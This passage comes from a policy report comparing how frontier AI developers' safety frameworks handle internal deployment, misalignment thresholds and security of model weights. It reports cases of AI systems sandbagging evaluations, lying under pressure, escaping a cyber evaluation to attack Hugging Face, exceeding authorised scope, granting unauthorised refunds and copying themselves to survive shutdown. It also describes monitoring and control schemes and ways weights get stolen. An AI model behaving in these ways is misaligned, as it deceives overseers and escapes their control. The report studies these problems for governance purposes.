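OpenAI's legal framework is narrower. It covers models deployed externally and "in some cases internally", but its internal rules address only risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. The wording probably follows California's requirement that developers address internal use. The internal rules would not cover an employee who used an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack, though that would be a serious danger.

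Anthropic relies mostly on disclosure. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report must cover any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic finds such a model between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next report must explain how the company decided to deploy the model internally and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

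These duties give outsiders more information than Google's rule does, because Google doesn't have to publish its safety cases. But the 30 days start when Anthropic determines that a model in internal use is riskier than its predecessors, which may be some time after staff began using it. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on the risk assessment.

Anthropic promises more for models at its automated-research threshold. It will keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that conflicts with its published principles, a practice it calls "eyes on everything". In its analysis, Anthropic also takes the danger from insiders more seriously than Google does. But it offers the stricter controls that match this danger only as recommendations for the whole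 industry, and does not promise to follow them alone. They include strong internal barriers and a usage policy that even the chief executive could not get round.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's updated framework promises to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use regularly, give the relevant authorities a summary where appropriate, and send faster updates if capabilities grow at an unprecedented rate. It does not tie these steps to a decision on whether staff may use the model. The same update changed Meta's response to a model reaching the critical threshold from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", so development could continue with safeguards.

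The remaining US frameworks offer less. Microsoft lists advanced autonomy, including AI research, among its risks, and its promise to pause development could apply to an unreleased model. Amazon also lists automated AI research, but its promise covers only deployment, although a developer can automate its own research without deploying anything to customers. The institute found no public plan at xAI for monitoring and controlling models in internal use, even though xAI's framework lists loss of control as a risk.

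### G42, Naver and the Chinese documents

G42 has separate levels for deployment and security, and only the security levels clearly apply to a model that never leaves the company. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) describes G42's mitigation measures as meant to protect products it will deploy externally against misuse. The measures in G42's own summary, which include prompt filtering, real-time monitoring and phased rollouts, fit that description.

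A G42 model used only by staff would therefore have to meet only the security levels. Level 2 requires access controls and simulated attacks. Level 3 adds encryption, requires several people to approve access, and calls for a "zero-trust" design, in which the system checks every request, whoever makes it. These measures make theft harder and limit which employees can reach the weights. They protect much less against an agent that misuses legitimate access.

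Neither G42's framework nor Google's requires deployment safeguards against staff who misuse a model. The main difference is that Google also has thresholds for AI research and for models that could evade oversight, while G42 has thresholds only for biological threats and cyberattacks. A G42 agent that automated the company's research would not cross either one. G42 evaluates its models throughout their life, so it might notice the ability, but its framework would not require a response. The omission is minor for now if G42's models are far from able to do such work.

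Naver names loss of control as a risk, which seems to call for a rule on internal use, but its only promise to hold a model back concerns deployment. That promise would restrict staff use if "deployment" includes internal use. If the word means only offering a system to users, Naver could find a dangerous ability in a scheduled test and still let its staff use the model. METR's comparison doesn't make clear which meaning Naver intended.

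On paper, the Shanghai framework applies before release, because some of the dangers it covers, such as uncontrolled AI research and scheming, can arise entirely inside a laboratory. But its red-line rule leaves open whether a developer must suspend development or only deployment, and a developer that suspended only deployment might keep using the model internally.

DeepSeek's tiers apply to unreleased models but concern the publication of weights. As Yicai Global described them, they do not limit what DeepSeek's staff may do with an L3 model while the ethics committee considers whether to release it.

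### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

In the survey for its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies about internal deployment, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai responded. The institute distinguished development access, which only specific teams have, from broad deployment, in which many teams use a model for normal work. It asked what safety testing and safeguards companies required for broad deployment, and whether outside testers finished before or after that deployment.

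Z.ai gave the most surprising answers, because it had no published framework at all. It reported formal risk management for internal deployment, with less stringent requirements than for external release, covering situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances), scheming, AI research and cyber offence. It also said it had these safeguards:

- It applies protections against misuse while the model is running, including for cyber and biological risks.
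- It logs everything staff enter and everything the model produces, and keeps the logs for at least 30 days.
- It analyses all internal interactions for abnormal activity, including unexpected attempts by the model to act in the real world.
- It monitors output live and automatically edits or regenerates suspicious responses.

The institute's list also included restricting access to "helpful-only" models, which are versions trained to comply without refusing. Z.ai did not select this measure. The omission matters because these models, though useful for testing, are risky in the hands of careless staff.

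Taken at face value, these answers describe stronger day-to-day controls than most published US rules require. They deserve some caution because Z.ai chose them from a list the institute had written, no outsider confirmed them, and ticking a box takes little effort. Z.ai also reported a safety team of ten or more technical staff focused on the immediate safety of its products, which seems small for the work it described. The institute credited Z.ai with some measures against internal threats, but still gave it an F for existential safety, the category that includes internal monitoring.

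Even if Z.ai exaggerated its controls, its claim to manage scheming and AI research as internal risks is evidence against the idea that Chinese developers lack this provision because they do not recognise the danger. Its answers fit better with the policy being new, or with the company seeing no reason to publish its internal rules. However, this is evidence about only one company. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not return the survey, and the institute found no public plan for internal monitoring at either.

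The US answers were less clear-cut. OpenAI described a system for monitoring its internal coding agents, in which a strong reasoning model reads each agent's full conversation, including its reasoning and tool use, and alerts the company to actions that may conflict with the user's intent or company rules. Anthropic called its safeguards for broad internal use "nuanced" and said they depend on the product, the type of harm and the use, which gives outsiders little to check.

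In the survey, at least one company said that outside testers finished before broad internal deployment, and at least one said that they finished afterwards. In the latter case, many teams may already have been using a model with dangerous abilities that nobody outside the company had examined. The institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad use, "rather than after".

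### The Hugging Face attack as a test of the rules

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cyber evaluation without any customer misuse or theft of the weights. The attack shows how these rules work when something goes wrong before release.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework came closest to covering the case because it extends to agents used only inside the company. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, it calls for the kinds of safeguards that might have stopped the attack, such as a monitor that escalates harmful actions and a person who must approve them. But the requirement applies to large-scale internal deployment, and it is debatable whether an evaluation counts as deployment. The monitoring that OpenAI had described to the institute covered its standard internal coding agents, which are a different setting from a cyber evaluation.

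The legal framework's clause on models that circumvent oversight also fits the case, although it covers internal models only in some cases. OpenAI's incident plan applied most clearly, and it also calls for longer-term fixes to the root cause. In August, OpenAI paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra and part of its training, which went further than its published rules for internal use clearly required.

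The other frameworks would probably have done no better at preventing the attack. Google's cyber threshold does not require deployment safeguards for internal use, so any such requirement would have depended on whether the model had reached another threshold and whether the evaluation counted as high-risk. Anthropic might have had to publish an analysis if the model was significantly riskier than its predecessors, but possibly only after the attack. G42's security levels protect the model's weights, but the weights were not moved.

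## Criteria for misalignment and deception

Rules for internal use work only if a developer can tell which of its models might act against its wishes. This is harder than finding a model that could help someone build a weapon, which a tester can do by asking for that help and judging the answer. To find a misaligned model, the tester has to know what the model can do, what it tends to do, and whether it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

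METR uses the term deceptive alignment for cases where a model appears to share its developers' objectives while they monitor it but secretly pursues conflicting ones. It found that only some frameworks cover this danger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, and several developers added sections on misalignment in 2025.

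A framework can mention loss of control as a risk, describe a test for it, or set a threshold at which the developer must act. Without a threshold, a developer could discover that its model deceives testers, do nothing, and still comply with its framework.

The table sorts the frameworks on this basis. The entries for Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reflect texts in force by mid-2026. xAI's entry reflects its August 2025 framework, and DeepSeek's reflects its December 2026 summary. The entries for other companies follow METR's December 2025 record.

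| Developer | What it mentions | Test | Threshold that triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Misalignment | Evaluations of stealth and situational awareness | Yes, leading to regular risk assessments and, if needed, safeguards |
| xAI | Loss of control | MASK, a benchmark of lying under pressure | Yes, a dishonesty rate below 50% for deployment |
| Anthropic | Misalignment, including sabotage | Analysis in its Risk Reports | Yes, but it triggers publication |
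| OpenAI | Sandbagging; undermining safeguards | Under research | None specific to these; a High cyber rating triggers safeguards |
| Meta | Loss of control | Regular assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use | Unclear for loss of control |
| Microsoft | Advanced autonomy | Capability assessment | For autonomy only |
| Amazon | Automated AI research | Capability evaluation | For research ability only |
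| Magic | Autonomous replication; AI research | Promised before it deploys frontier coding models | Illustrative levels |
| NVIDIA | Autonomy, as a factor in other risks | None specific to misalignment | None |
| G42 | Autonomous operation, as a possible addition | None specific to misalignment | None |
| Naver | Loss of control | Every three months, or sooner after a sixfold rise in performance | None |
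| DeepSeek | Loss of control | Comparison with rival models and red lines | Yes, for publishing weights |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication | Experiments on released models | Yellow and red lines that bind no company |

### Google's threshold for stealth

Google has the most developed criterion. Version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, included exploratory levels for misalignment. Google had set out two illustrative levels of "instrumental reasoning", the ability to work out which steps would serve a goal, including evading oversight. A model at the lower level understood its situation well enough, and could act stealthily enough, that it might undermine human control without added safeguards. Google proposed monitoring such a model's written reasoning automatically. Models at the higher level might get past that monitoring,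 and Google had not settled on a response to them.

Version 3.1 instead has a single threshold, called Stealth and Situational Awareness. Google defines situational awareness as the ability to discover and use relevant details of the model's setting, and stealth as the ability to get round basic oversight. A model reaches the threshold when these abilities mean that, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The wording is cautious because Google doesn't have to show that the model would do this.

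Google must then regularly assess the remaining risk, based on the model's abilities and tendencies and the company's defences. Google can accept the risk if safeguards have reduced it enough, or if the company judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

Google's framework allows it to accept the risk based on the model's tendencies alone. This is a weakness because a model that has reached this threshold is, by definition, good at working out its circumstances, so it may also be good at recognising a test and behaving well during it. Google's other evidence, about abilities and defences, is harder for a model to distort.

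The 2026 revision replaced the old illustrative levels with a threshold that comes with a procedure, but demoted the criterion to a "tracked" level, which Google uses for significant harm short of severe harm. Google therefore recommends no particular security level for models that reach it, and requires alert thresholds and safety cases only for critical levels. Google expects misalignment to become a severe risk when a model can also accelerate or automate AI research. This view is defensible, but a model that could significantly undermine human control already sounds like a severe risk.

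### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI's criterion has the advantage of being a number. Its framework makes a dishonesty rate of less than 50% on the MASK benchmark a condition for deploying a model.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure for the same benchmark, which they used for version 1.5 of the Shanghai laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Testers ask a model a question neutrally to find out what it believes. They then ask the same question in a setting that gives the model a reason to say something else, and follow up with questions about its honesty. The model counts as dishonest if its answer under pressure contradicts its earlier one.

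The benchmark avoids counting ignorance as deception. For example, a model lies if it states in a neutral conversation that a company's product failed a safety test, then claims that the product passed when testers tell it to answer a journalist as the company's spokesperson. If the model had believed all along that the product passed, it would be wrong but not dishonest.

A limit of 50% is very lenient, since a model that lied in 499 of 1,000 such cases would meet it. MASK also measures something narrower than misalignment, because the pressure to lie comes from the prompt. A model with a hidden aim might lie only when lying served that aim, and could still score well. A poor score is still a problem, because a developer can't rely on what such a model reports about its own work.

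xAI's limit may be lenient because most models do badly on this test. In the Shanghai laboratory's 2025 experiments, about 83% yielded to pressure, which is what 15 of the 18 models would come to. An outsider can also run the benchmark on a released model and check whether it meets the limit, which is not possible with Google's threshold. But xAI describes its metrics in the excerpt that METR reprints as ones it "may utilize", which makes the commitment sound less firm than the number suggests.

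### OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI classifies sandbagging and undermining safeguards as "research categories". Sandbagging means deliberately performing badly in a test, and undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers or sabotaging the code that monitors a model. OpenAI promises to study how harm could occur in these categories and how to measure it. It sets no High or Critical level for them, so no finding about sandbagging alone obliges it to hold back a model.

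This is a serious gap because OpenAI's other thresholds depend on honest test results. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon but deliberately failed the biology tests, OpenAI might rate it below High and not apply the safeguards required at that level. OpenAI argues for waiting because a threshold is useful only if the company can measure the risk reliably. This is reasonable, but it means that OpenAI's least specific rule covers the models that are best at evading tests.

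OpenAI's trigger for misalignment safeguards is indirect, since it requires them for large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. This would miss a model that deceives its testers but is mediocre at hacking. OpenAI has also acted without a trigger. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for straying outside its authorised scope, although the Preparedness Framework had no threshold for that behaviour.

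METR's December 2025 comparison did not list misalignment among the risks Anthropic covered. Anthropic's current policy treats it as a separate risk, but whether the company must publish an analysis depends on how far a model's risk exceeds that of the models in earlier reports. Several modest increases in a row could therefore pass without requiring one. Outsiders can criticise a published analysis, but it will not necessarily change how Anthropic uses the model.

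Meta added its loss-of-control provisions in the same update that replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" at its critical threshold. If the softer response also applies to loss of control, Meta's framework now covers that risk but does not require a "Stop" at the critical threshold.

The remaining US frameworks cover abilities that would make a misaligned model more dangerous, such as working independently or doing AI research, but not misalignment itself. Magic's comes closest, with illustrative levels for a model that can copy itself and keep itself running. Magic promised to develop detailed evaluations before deploying frontier coding models.

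Of the nine US developers, only Google and xAI have a threshold for a model's own deceptive behaviour or ability to evade control that affects whether they may deploy it. Google ranks its threshold below its critical ones, and xAI's relies on a single benchmark with a lenient limit. Neither threshold requires the company to stop training. Most US frameworks therefore lack a misalignment threshold, as do the non-Western frameworks without one.

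### What the non-Western companies promise

G42's framework has no criterion for misalignment and mentions autonomous operation only as a possible addition for "high-impact use cases". G42 probably postponed the subject until its models became more capable. It is unlikely to have been unaware of the danger, because it wrote the framework with METR, which has long studied autonomous AI. Meta's framework also left out loss of control until 2026.

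Naver names loss of control as one of its two main risks. In this respect it is ahead of G42 and several US companies. It evaluates its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance has risen sixfold. The sixfold rule brings an evaluation forward only if performance grows by more than about 82% a month, the rate at which it would rise sixfold in three months.

Google must fully assess a new model before its first external release and reassess later versions after a substantial change. Naver's fixed schedule could catch a gradual change that nobody had considered substantial. But Naver has no capability thresholds, so its staff could evaluate a model four times a year, find it harder to control each time, and have no rule for what to do next.

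DeepSeek's policy covers loss of control and connects it, through three tiers, to the decision to publish a model's weights. This gives loss of control more weight than it has in Amazon's or NVIDIA's framework. But the tiers compare a model with its rivals, which fits loss of control badly. DeepSeek can compare models' hacking skills, and it makes some sense to worry less about a skill that is already available everywhere. Whether a model deceives its overseers depends on its own training, and comparing it with rivals gives little evidence of that.

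### Deception tests in Shanghai

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has done far more testing for deception than any non-Western company has promised in a policy. For the lab's July 2025 report, Chen and colleagues tested 18 models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They placed most models in the green zone for strategic deception and scheming, but put some reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, in the yellow zone.

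The deception tests included MASK and a test of sandbagging, in which the researchers measured each model's score on a general knowledge exam, told it to aim for a particular lower score, and compared the results. Models that were better at following instructions were also better at underperforming on request. Following instructions is normally a sign of good training, but here it makes a model easier to use for cheating an evaluation. Because the researchers asked for the lower scores, the experiment shows that models can sandbag, but not that they would do so for reasons of their own. Developers need evidence on both to know whether they can trust their safety tests.

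Version 1.5, from February 2026, covers 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-4.7. To study where dishonesty comes from, Liu and colleagues retrained four open-weight models, three Chinese and one from Google, on examples containing mistakes in mathematics, code or medicine. The models became more dishonest on unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Subtle mistakes sometimes increased dishonesty as much as severe ones.

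The team then mixed flawed medical examples into clean training data, lowering their share from 50% to 1%. Dishonesty fell only slightly as the data became cleaner. With only 1% flawed examples, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B was still about 30 percentage points more dishonest than the original model, and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B about 24 points. The team also trained models on conversations rated highly by simulated biased users, which increased dishonesty even though nobody had intended to teach it.

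The experiment took place in laboratory conditions, with artificial users and a few narrow subjects, and dishonest answers on a benchmark fall far short of a model escaping human control. Still, it suggests that a criterion should require developers to test for dishonesty again after each round of training, including training that looks harmless.

### Uncontrolled AI research and self-replication

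The laboratory defines uncontrolled AI research as a case in which a model appears to follow its developers' objectives during development while secretly optimising for something else. In 2025 the researchers told models that they were either under evaluation or deployed. Some advanced reasoning models behaved moderately worse when told they were deployed, but no model reached the yellow zone. A second experiment, in which models labelled their own outputs as safe or unsafe, found no clear sign of deception.

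The 2026 tests covered agents that learn from their own experience. The team gave 11 models a memory of past actions and the rewards for them, then a new task in sales, customer service, medicine or finance. In customer service, almost no model behaved unsafely without the memory, but with it ten of the 11 did so in at least 90% of cases. A typical mistake was offering unauthorised refunds because refunds had earned good ratings before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved safely in every case. The samples were small, with 40 cases in total, and another AI model judged the results.

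In a larger test of 371 cases, agents searched GitHub for code and found projects containing malicious code. Most agents used it. The team then added a reminder to treat outside code as potentially unsafe.

| Model | Used malicious code, no reminder | Used malicious code, with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 95% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 86% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 84% | 21% |
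| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | 93% | 60% |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 94% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 (MiniMax) | 82% | 66% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | 70% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 (ByteDance) | 88% | 83% |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 88% | 87% |
| Seed-OSS-36B (ByteDance) | 89% | 89% |

Without the safety reminder, US and Chinese models did about equally badly. With it, three of the four US models improved greatly and the Chinese models much less. This difference in how models respond to safety instructions could come from their training, their general ability or both. It is little evidence about hidden aims, because an agent that runs malicious code by mistake is a security problem but is careless rather than deceptive. The same caution applies to the memory experiment, where agents copied a shortcut that had worked before.

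The self-replication tests used Kubernetes, software that runs copies of a service across a group of computers. The agent had to keep its service available while an automated process kept shutting down copies of it. To succeed, it had to create a separate service that the process did not target. The researchers ran these tests on 21 variants of models from 2025 and earlier, not on the newer models.

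Fourteen of the 21 models never succeeded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 70% of attempts, DeepSeek-V3 in 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%. Many models also created more copies than they needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash made more than three copies in 80% of attempts but completed the task in only 20%.

Liu and colleagues describe the successful cases as escapes, which makes them sound more alarming than they were. The agent had instructions to keep the service running and take appropriate measures, and it had permission to create new services on the same computers. It copied itself because that was a sensible way to do its job. The excess copies are more worrying, because the task did not require them. A threshold for self-replication would have to distinguish an agent that copies itself to follow instructions from one that does so against them, and these results don't separate the two.

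### Whether the results bind a developer

None of these results binds any company, because the laboratory tested other organisations' models and their developers had not agreed to act on its findings. Even a red-zone result in 2025 would have led only to a recommendation to suspend. The 2026 chapters on deception, AI research and self-replication mostly report rates without assigning models to zones, so readers cannot tell which rates the researchers would consider unacceptable. China's national AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 also names loss of control, but it doesn't require companies to act on the laboratory's findings.

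In Z.ai's open-weight framework, Tse and colleagues adopt the red and yellow lines from version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework, which include lines for loss of control. But they deliberately leave loss of control out of their own list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights increases this risk compared with offering the model as a paid service. They promise to add it if such evidence appears.

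The experiments on flawed training data are a reason to doubt this. A business that downloads an open-weight model and trains it on its own slightly faulty records could make it dishonest without noticing. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary retraining can weaken a model's safeguards, and that businesses may never install a corrected version. Customers can also retrain some closed models, but the company that hosts a closed model can test the result and withdraw it, whereas Z.ai could not recall a model already on someone else's computers.

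The omission is the clearest case of a Chinese company's staff considering loss of control and deciding to leave it out of a framework, so it is better evidence of how they view the risk than the absence of a policy would be. They gave a reason related to open weights and did not dismiss the danger. In the 2026 survey, Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it manages scheming as a risk in its internal models. If this is accurate, the company takes deception more seriously in-house than in the framework it helped to write.

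## Security levels for model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can use them like those of any open-weight model, including by removing the safeguards. Google gives this as a reason for protecting weights. Magic, a US developer of coding models, writes that its deployment safeguards are "generally contingent on the models being securely in our possession". A company's commitments to safe release therefore offer little protection if its weights are stolen.

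Running a stolen model costs far less than training one. RAND (2024), a nonprofit US research organisation, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief also needs to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but might work that out from the weights. RAND counts at least one permanent leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

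### RAND's five levels

The security levels that Google and Anthropic refer to come from RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. It then defined five levels by the kind of attacker each should usually stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

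| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers making untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication; access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers; mandatory outside security reviews |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and insiders | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy; approval by several people |
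| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers of security |

The hardware limit at level 4 works because frontier models are so large. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the system holding them can send out only one megabyte a second, copying them takes about 23 days, which gives the developer time to notice. Some of RAND's experts considered this measure extremely useful, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and would hinder legitimate work.

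Experts agreed strongly about levels 1 and 2 but only weakly about levels 4 and 5. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. A company that promises level 4 is therefore committing to a standard that specialists define much less clearly than level 2. Level 4 is also much harder to reach than level 3, since eight of the 38 attack methods are probably feasible only for the attackers that levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop.

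RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for it. AI developers' actual security may be much weaker. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers' staff sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, which would fall short of level 2. This is one person's account, but it is a reason not to assume that a company has reached a level just because its policy mentions it.

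### Levels in the US frameworks

The entries below for Google and Anthropic come from their 2026 policies, but Anthropic's does not list the attackers that its existing security should stop, so that list comes from version 2.2 (May 2025). The other developers' entries come from the texts that METR excerpted in December 2025.

| Developer | How security rises with capability | Attackers named |
|---|---|---|
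| Google (3.1) | Levels 2+, 3 and 4, each tied to a threshold | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups at 2+; RAND's attackers above that |
| Anthropic (3.4; attackers from 2.2) | One current standard; level 4 only as advice to the industry | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, most insiders, untargeted state campaigns |
| Microsoft | Baseline, High and Critical | Most cybercrime groups and insiders at High |
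| Meta | Moderate, High and Critical | None; each tier limits who has access |
| OpenAI | Required practices at High, more at Critical | None in the list of practices |
| Magic | Stronger measures once models show dangerous skills | Non-state actors, and eventually states |
| Amazon | One set of measures at its critical thresholds | None |
| xAI | One standard | A motivated non-state actor |
| NVIDIA | One set of measures for frontier models | None |
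| G42 | Four levels | State-sponsored groups from level 2 |
| Naver | No provision | None |

Google follows RAND most closely. Version 3.0 of its framework recommended RAND's level 2 for models that reached its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. In April 2026 Google replaced level 2, which does not cover insiders, with its own level 2+, which does. The additions may include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks on staff with sensitive access, and round-the-clock searches for intruders. Google recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that can do all the work of any of its AI research teams.

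Google guards a model that can automate AI research more closely than one that helps make biological weapons. It reasons that the people who would gain most from help with a weapon have modest resources and probably couldn't break into its systems. A model that can do AI research would be most useful to a thief with a lot of computing power, such as a state, which could use it to build far more powerful AI. Google accepts that states might also want a model that helps with cyberattacks, but it expects automated defences to limit the harm and thinks stronger security would hold back innovation too much.

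A weakness of the argument about weapons is that a skilled group could steal the weights and publish them, allowing a small group that could not have broken into Google to download them. Google says that a leak of such a model could be highly damaging, but it sets the security level by what the likely users could steal themselves.

The levels are also recommendations, so Google can accept weaker security if it judges it adequate. Google aligns with RAND's goals but not with RAND's list of measures. RAND allows for this, since it offers the list as guidance, not as a compliance standard. But aligning only with the goals makes it hard for an outsider to check a claim to have reached "level 3". The Future of Life Institute noted in late 2025 that version 3.0 of Google's framework did not specify measures for its levels. Version 3.1 gives examples for each level, all introduced with "may include".

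Anthropic has one standard in force, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under it, in May 2025. That month, Anthropic also narrowed the threats the standard covers. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that dangerous users were more likely to get an unguarded one through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards.

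That is a reasonable ranking of the risks, at least for weapons where many people would have to try before one succeeded. But RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant danger, and RAND's level 3 covers them. ASL-3 therefore seems to fall between RAND's levels 2 and 3.

In its current policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It believes the industry needs security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can replace the scarce experts needed to design new chemical or biological weapons, or can automate AI research, but it doesn't promise to reach that level alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes this as a move from a required mitigation to an industry-wide recommendation, and adds that Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had. For models that automate research,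 Anthropic plans to complete "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, but doesn't commit to a level of security that the research must achieve.

Google attaches a similar condition to its top level, which it says the whole field must adopt. Both companies reason that protecting one model from theft by states achieves little if a rival's equivalent model is easier to steal. The two US developers that refer most directly to RAND's levels have each made level 4, where the cost rises sharply, depend partly on what others do.

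Microsoft's High tier is close to RAND's level 3. Microsoft must encrypt the weights, restrict access mainly to core research, safety and security staff, and hire or simulate attackers to test the defences. For Critical models, Microsoft promises its strongest safeguards but says the methods need more work. It expects to use tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on bandwidth, which resemble RAND's level 4, but Microsoft does not name the attackers these measures should stop.

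Meta and OpenAI also tie security to capability, but they don't specify which attackers it must stop. Meta restricts models rated High to a core research team. It restricts models rated Critical, its highest risk level, to a small number of experts and protects them against theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". OpenAI requires practices such as access management, secure development and auditing at High. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework left the controls for Critical largely unspecified, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level.

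### Controls without levels

Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA describe security measures without assigning them levels. Amazon's description is the most concrete. It trains models in isolated computing environments, encrypts the data and intermediate versions of each model, and requires staff to log in with physical security tokens. Outsiders can learn more about Amazon's current security from this than about Google's from its table. But for models that reach a critical threshold, Amazon promises only to apply measures that prevent unauthorised access. It does not describe how those would be stronger than its current ones, or whether they should stop a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence agency.

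xAI does name an attacker. It claims that its security is already sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor, which is a claim that a good security audit could test. The standard does not rise as models improve, so xAI has promised no protection against states for any future model. xAI also guards against distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Distillation lets a rival copy much of a model's ability without touching its weights, and RAND lists it as one of its 38 methods of attack.

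NVIDIA's commitment is the least detailed. When a model shows frontier capabilities before release, the company will "initially restrict access" to the weights to essential staff and apply rigorous security protocols. NVIDIA does not define "rigorous" or specify how long the initial restriction lasts.

The law does not require graded levels either. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further by requiring signatories to state which attackers their security is meant to stop. Amazon's excerpted clauses would meet California's requirement but not the EU's.

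### G42, Naver and the Shanghai framework

G42 has the kind of graded scheme that Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA lack, and it defines its four levels largely by attacker, as RAND does:

- Level 1 is for models with minimal dangerous abilities. They need no new security, and G42 may release them as open source.
- Level 2 should make it highly unlikely that a malicious person or organisation could obtain the weights, including criminals, terrorists and state-sponsored groups.
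- Level 3 should resist concerted attempts, with support from state programmes, to steal the weights or key algorithmic secrets.
- Level 4 should resist concerted attempts, with support from state programmes, to steal the weights.

On paper, G42's security levels are more ambitious than those in most of the US texts. They cover attacks by state-sponsored groups from level 2, whereas Google's 2+ is designed to stop insiders and non-state attackers. But the wording of levels 3 and 4 is nearly the same, and level 3 covers algorithmic secrets that level 4 doesn't mention, so the definitions give G42 little help in deciding which of the two a model needs. The choice matters because G42 has promised to pause capability development when it cannot reach the required level.

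G42's goals also seem more ambitious than its measures. At level 2 it lists access controls and simulated attacks, which RAND would consider far too little against a capable state. The encryption, shared approval and zero-trust design at G42's level 3 mostly correspond to measures that RAND introduces at levels 1 to 3. G42 planned to put basic security in place within six months of adopting the framework and to expand its safeguards over the following six, but its summary of the plan gives no date for reaching any level. The scheme probably reflects both serious intent and the ease of adopting another organisation's template, as METR and SaferAI helped G42 write it.

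METR found no provision on weight security in Naver's framework. This is a serious omission because Naver's main promise is to deploy a system only with guardrails that have proven effective, and a thief would get the model without those guardrails. Naver may still protect its weights, since most large technology companies have ordinary security that would cover much of RAND's level 1. But it has not promised to strengthen its security if a model becomes dangerous.

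The Shanghai framework's position on weight security is less clear. Chen and colleagues' summary includes a "threat source" in the analysis of each risk, so the framework does consider who might cause harm. The summary doesn't give a weight security level for the yellow or red zone, or identify which thieves a developer should be able to stop. However, it is short and could easily omit a requirement in the full framework, so it is weak evidence of a gap.

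### What a security level means for open weights

RAND excludes published models from its scheme because securing particular copies has no value once anyone can download the model. Leading Chinese developers publish the weights of most of their flagship models, so rules against weight theft would matter for those models only until release. The lack of such rules at a company like Z.ai is therefore much weaker evidence of carelessness than it would be at Anthropic.

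For an open-weight developer, the decision to publish a model's weights takes the place of a security level. Published weights have no protection, so a consistent policy would allow publication only for models that need none. G42's scheme works this way, since it mentions open-source release only at level 1. DeepSeek's tiers also restrict publication, but a model can drop to a lower tier once rivals catch up.

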